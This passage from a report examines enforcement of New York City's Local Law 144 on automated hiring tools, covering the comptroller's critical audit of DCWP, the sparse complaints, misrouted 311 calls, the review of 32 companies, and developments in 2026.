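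Groves and colleagues propose putting duties on vendors as well, which would help with access to data. They also propose professional standards for auditors. New York City may not be able to regulate vendors based elsewhere. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should at least be able to run inputs they choose through a tool, so they don't depend entirely on records the company selects. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators repeat a small random sample of audits in depth, to deter companies from supplying false data.

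Better calculations would not make employers publish bad results. Wright and colleagues suggest that a future law could set a minimum impact ratio, but this would also give employers with poor results another reason to decide that their tools are exempt. They consider it most important to take most of that decision away from employers by covering any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it.

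## Complaints, investigations and the state comptroller's audit

Employers decide for themselves whether Local Law 144 covers their tools. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has relied mostly on complaints from job seekers to identify employers that decide wrongly, and it received two complaints from July 2023 to June 2025.

Hoodline (2026), a local news site, took that figure from New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's audit of DCWP's enforcement, published on December 2, 2025. The comptroller judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), one of several law-firm summaries. According to Timko and Schmidt, the comptroller's staff interviewed officials at DCWP, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation and the Commission on Human Rights, read DCWP's procedures,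 tested the complaint system, and rechecked DCWP's review of 32 companies.

### Filing a complaint

Job applicants who suspect that software screened them out can complain to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Under the department's guidance, a complaint should include details of the job, the name and type of the tool, any notice the applicant received, and an explanation of the suspected violation.

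Rejected applicants probably don't know which tool the employer used, because even a lawful notice doesn't have to name it. If the employer broke the law by giving no notice, their only evidence that a tool was used is how quickly they were rejected. They also can't see how much weight the employer gave the tool, which usually determines whether the law applies.

DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, says a job applicant can report an employer for failing to conduct a bias audit, post a summary of it, or give notice. If she complains instead that the software rejected her because of her race, which may well be her main concern, DCWP will refer her to the Commission on Human Rights. If she proves that the audit is missing, the employer is fined, but her application is not reconsidered.

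Someone with a complaint can file online without creating an account, though the comptroller's staff found the online instructions unclear. Calling 311, the city's general information and complaint line, is less likely to work. The comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about AEDTs, and only three reached DCWP. 311 sent eight callers to the state Department of Labor, which does not enforce this city law, and told one to take the complaint to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (Leung, 2026) gives this breakdown. Leung sells compliance templates, but her numbers match DLA Piper's statement that 75% of the test calls never reached DCWP, and Timko and Schmidt also mention the caller sent back to the employer. With only 12 calls, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, though even 43% would be bad for a system that depends on complaints.

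Complaints that reached DCWP were not always usefully recorded. Timko and Schmidt report that most of the test calls never appeared in the system as AEDT complaints, and that complaint records lacked information about the problem or its outcome. DCWP was also late in introducing electronic records for phone complaints. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that DCWP had not checked whether 311 and its own intake process were picking up complaints under this law.

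### Why there were only two

Misrouted calls explain only a small part of the low number of complaints. If both complaints came by phone and one call in four got through, about eight people tried to complain in two years. That is still very few for a city where a single hospital system can get hundreds of thousands of job applications a year.

People complain to DCWP about other workplace laws. Its labor office received 2,494 complaints in 2025, 525 of them about protected time off, according to DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics*. Workers know when they haven't been paid for a sick day, but job applicants usually don't know that software has ranked them, and the Cornell-led team rarely found the public notices that are supposed to tell them.

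The count may also be too low, because it includes only the complaints that DCWP identified as being about AEDTs, and the agency failed to identify most of the test calls that way. Timko and Schmidt write that "many complaints are unresolved or inadequately reviewed", which is hard to reconcile with a total of two, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

The two complaints could reflect good compliance, very few covered tools, or widespread violations that applicants cannot see. DCWP could have tried to find out which by asking job seekers what they knew about the law, but the comptroller found that it had never evaluated why complaints were so rare.

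### The 32 companies

DCWP once looked for violations without waiting for complaints. It picked 32 companies from the Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) publications, reviewed the audits those companies had posted, and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

Timko and Schmidt describe 17 potential violations of the law's requirements, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. They don't give a number for each kind. Hoodline reports "at least 17 potential cases". The accounts don't make clear how many companies were involved, and one company could account for several, so it would be wrong to conclude that more than half of the 32 companies broke the law.

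The violations are also only potential. The comptroller's office doesn't enforce Local Law 144, and some of the companies may have a good explanation. For instance, an auditor who seems too close to a vendor might have no financial interest in it, and a summary that seems to be missing might be on another page.

Still, DCWP probably missed things. DLA Piper reports that the agency made its determinations without using its own "Enforcement Workbook", the formal procedure for such cases, or consulting the Office of Technology and Innovation. DCWP had arranged for that office to provide this kind of help and, as Cunningham and Witt note, had acknowledged that its own technical capability was limited.

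The ACLU-led team had trouble finding one required item, the date the employer began using the tool. Some employers may have put the date elsewhere on their sites, but the team's difficulty also suggests that anyone checking 32 postings against a list of the required items should have had more than one question.

Timko and Schmidt aren't neutral, because their employer, DCI, would gain from stricter enforcement. DCI also conducted many of the published audits, so some of the 17 potential violations may involve its own work.

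The bigger problem with the review is its choice of companies, all 32 of which had published an audit. The review therefore could not find companies that use a covered tool and have posted nothing, which are the most likely to be breaking the law. The comptroller's staff also searched federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for companies that might sell or use AEDTs. DCWP had not pursued leads of this kind.

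### Whether DCWP needs a complaint to investigate

Wright and colleagues wrote that DCWP lacks proactive investigatory powers, but the comptroller concluded that the law allows DCWP to enforce it proactively and that the agency rarely does.

The comptroller seems to be right that DCWP can enforce the law without waiting for a complaint. The statute's penalties do not depend on anyone having complained, and the city's lawyers can go to court to have a violation corrected. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's guide to the agency, describes DCWP as having investigative and litigation authority and its commissioner as having subpoena power. DCWP's conduct fits this reading. It reviewed 32 companies that nobody had complained about, and when the comptroller criticized it for relying on complaints, it cited a lack of resources and did not claim that it lacked the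 power to do more.

Wright and colleagues have a point about enforcement in practice, though. DCWP can open a case against any employer, but it has no list of employers that use automated hiring tools, because employers don't have to register them.

It is also unclear how much information DCWP could demand after opening a case. To show that a tool is an AEDT, it would usually need internal records or staff interviews that reveal how recruiters weigh the tool's score against other factors. WilmerHale discusses DCWP's subpoena power mainly in connection with the city's consumer protection law. DCWP doesn't appear to have tested that power against an employer that says its hiring software is exempt.

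### DCWP's reply

DCWP told the comptroller that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. It said it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited, and it acknowledged that the audit contained useful insights. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part.

According to Timko and Schmidt, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection agreed to give clearer instructions for filing complaints, provide training across its divisions, and track each case from intake through enforcement. For investigations, it agreed to consult the Office of Technology and Innovation, review bias audits more thoroughly, and monitor whether employers renew them each year. It also agreed to use interviews, demonstrations of the tools and system documentation, which are the kinds of evidence it would need to challenge an employer's claim to be exempt.

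DCWP declined to research why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations in other ways. It also declined to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller had identified, though it said it might look at some of them. DCWP probably counted this last answer as partial acceptance, because accepting 11 of the 13 recommendations at least in part leaves only two outright refusals.

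DCWP is correct that nobody has shown widespread non-compliance, and the 17 potential violations don't show it either. But DCWP had hardly looked for it, and can't say much about how many employers comply. Its evidence consisted of two complaints, received through a system that lost most of the test calls, and a review of companies that had already published audits. DCWP also turned down the two recommendations most likely to give it more information.

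DCWP's point about resources is stronger. At the end of 2025 its labor office had 43 staff, including 13 investigators, or about one investigator for every 190 complaints that year. It isn't clear whether these investigators would handle AEDT cases, but DCWP could reasonably give unpaid workers' cases priority over missing audit postings. An investigator could need weeks to work out whether an employer with no posted audit secretly depends on a covered tool.

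Much of what the comptroller wanted would take far fewer resources than that. Someone could check 32 posted summaries against the law's list of required items in a few days. Free technical help was available from another city office. The labor office took part in 331 outreach events in 2025, and at some of these it could have told job seekers about the law and asked whether they had seen a notice. A shortage of investigators is a reason not to investigate every employer in the city, but it doesn't explain why DCWP did little with 17 specific leads that someone else had already found.

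The refusals also limit what the accepted recommendations can do. Better complaint handling helps only applicants who realize they have something to complain about, and checking for annual renewals covers only employers that have posted an audit before. If DCWP did only what it promised, an employer that had used a covered tool since 2023 and never posted anything would face about the same risk of enforcement as before.

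### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine became DCWP commissioner a month after the comptroller's report. He had run the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection under Lina Khan, where he had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. WilmerHale reported in November 2026 that Mayor Zohran Mamdani had expanded the agency's budget and staff, and that it had a new Research and Analytics Division for complex, data-driven investigations. These changes weaken the old argument about limited resources. The previous leadership apparently made the refusals, so Levine may not feel bound by them.

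DCWP has used its new capacity, but its big cases have been under laws other than Local Law 144. The data division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. In July the agency settled with Walgreens and three other companies for more than $2.3 million over scheduling and paid time off, according to Law360's *NYC Hits Walgreens, 3 Others With $2.3M In Worker Pay Fines*.

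Levine also spoke about AI on September 30 at the City University of New York's law school. New York City Policy Forum's *Governing AI for Workers and Consumers* (2026) had advertised the address as being about "using existing tools" and adding new guardrails. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) summarized his strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. Local Law 144 is an existing law. WilmerHale advised companies to inventory their AEDTs, but that advice reflects the firm's estimate of what might happen to its clients and isn't evidence that DCWP has opened a case.

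On October 5 the City Council held an AI oversight hearing, which the city said was the first of its kind in the world. CBS News covered it in *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026). Levine, AI companies, worker advocates and former AI researchers appeared, and one of the former researchers warned of human extinction. McDonough's (2026) headline was *Leading AI companies fail to impress at City Council AI hearing*.

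In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) presents the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objections and discusses proposals on chatbots, deepfakes, incident reports, whistleblower rewards and outside validation of AI systems before companies can sell them. The bills before the Council that day did not focus on hiring software, and Tomkowitz doesn't describe any of them as amending Local Law 144.

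Local Law 25 of 2026, the New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report*, orders a study of how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees. The study could produce some of the information that DCWP declined to collect, but it is not about whether employers have posted their audits. In May, Hoodline reported on a Council bill to create a city AI office with its own online complaint portal, and linked the bill to the comptroller's findings. The office would do public outreach and could recommend enforcement or refer cases to other agencies. Applicants who didn't know that software had screened them would be no more likely to use the new portal than the old one.

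As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of an investigation, penalty or settlement under Local Law 144 that year. DCWP doesn't have to announce ongoing investigations, so there may be one that isn't publicly known. The comptroller doesn't appear to have published a follow-up audit either. His office released a report on AI in New York City in August 2026, but it examined city agencies' own use of AI (City & State, 2026).

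It is also hard to tell how many of its promises DCWP has kept. In late August, Cunningham and Witt still wrote that compliance could tighten quickly "if DCWP implements the audit's recommendations". That month, DCWP's page for job seekers listed no educational events on the law since May 2023 and still had a note near the top that enforcement "will begin" on July 5, 2023.
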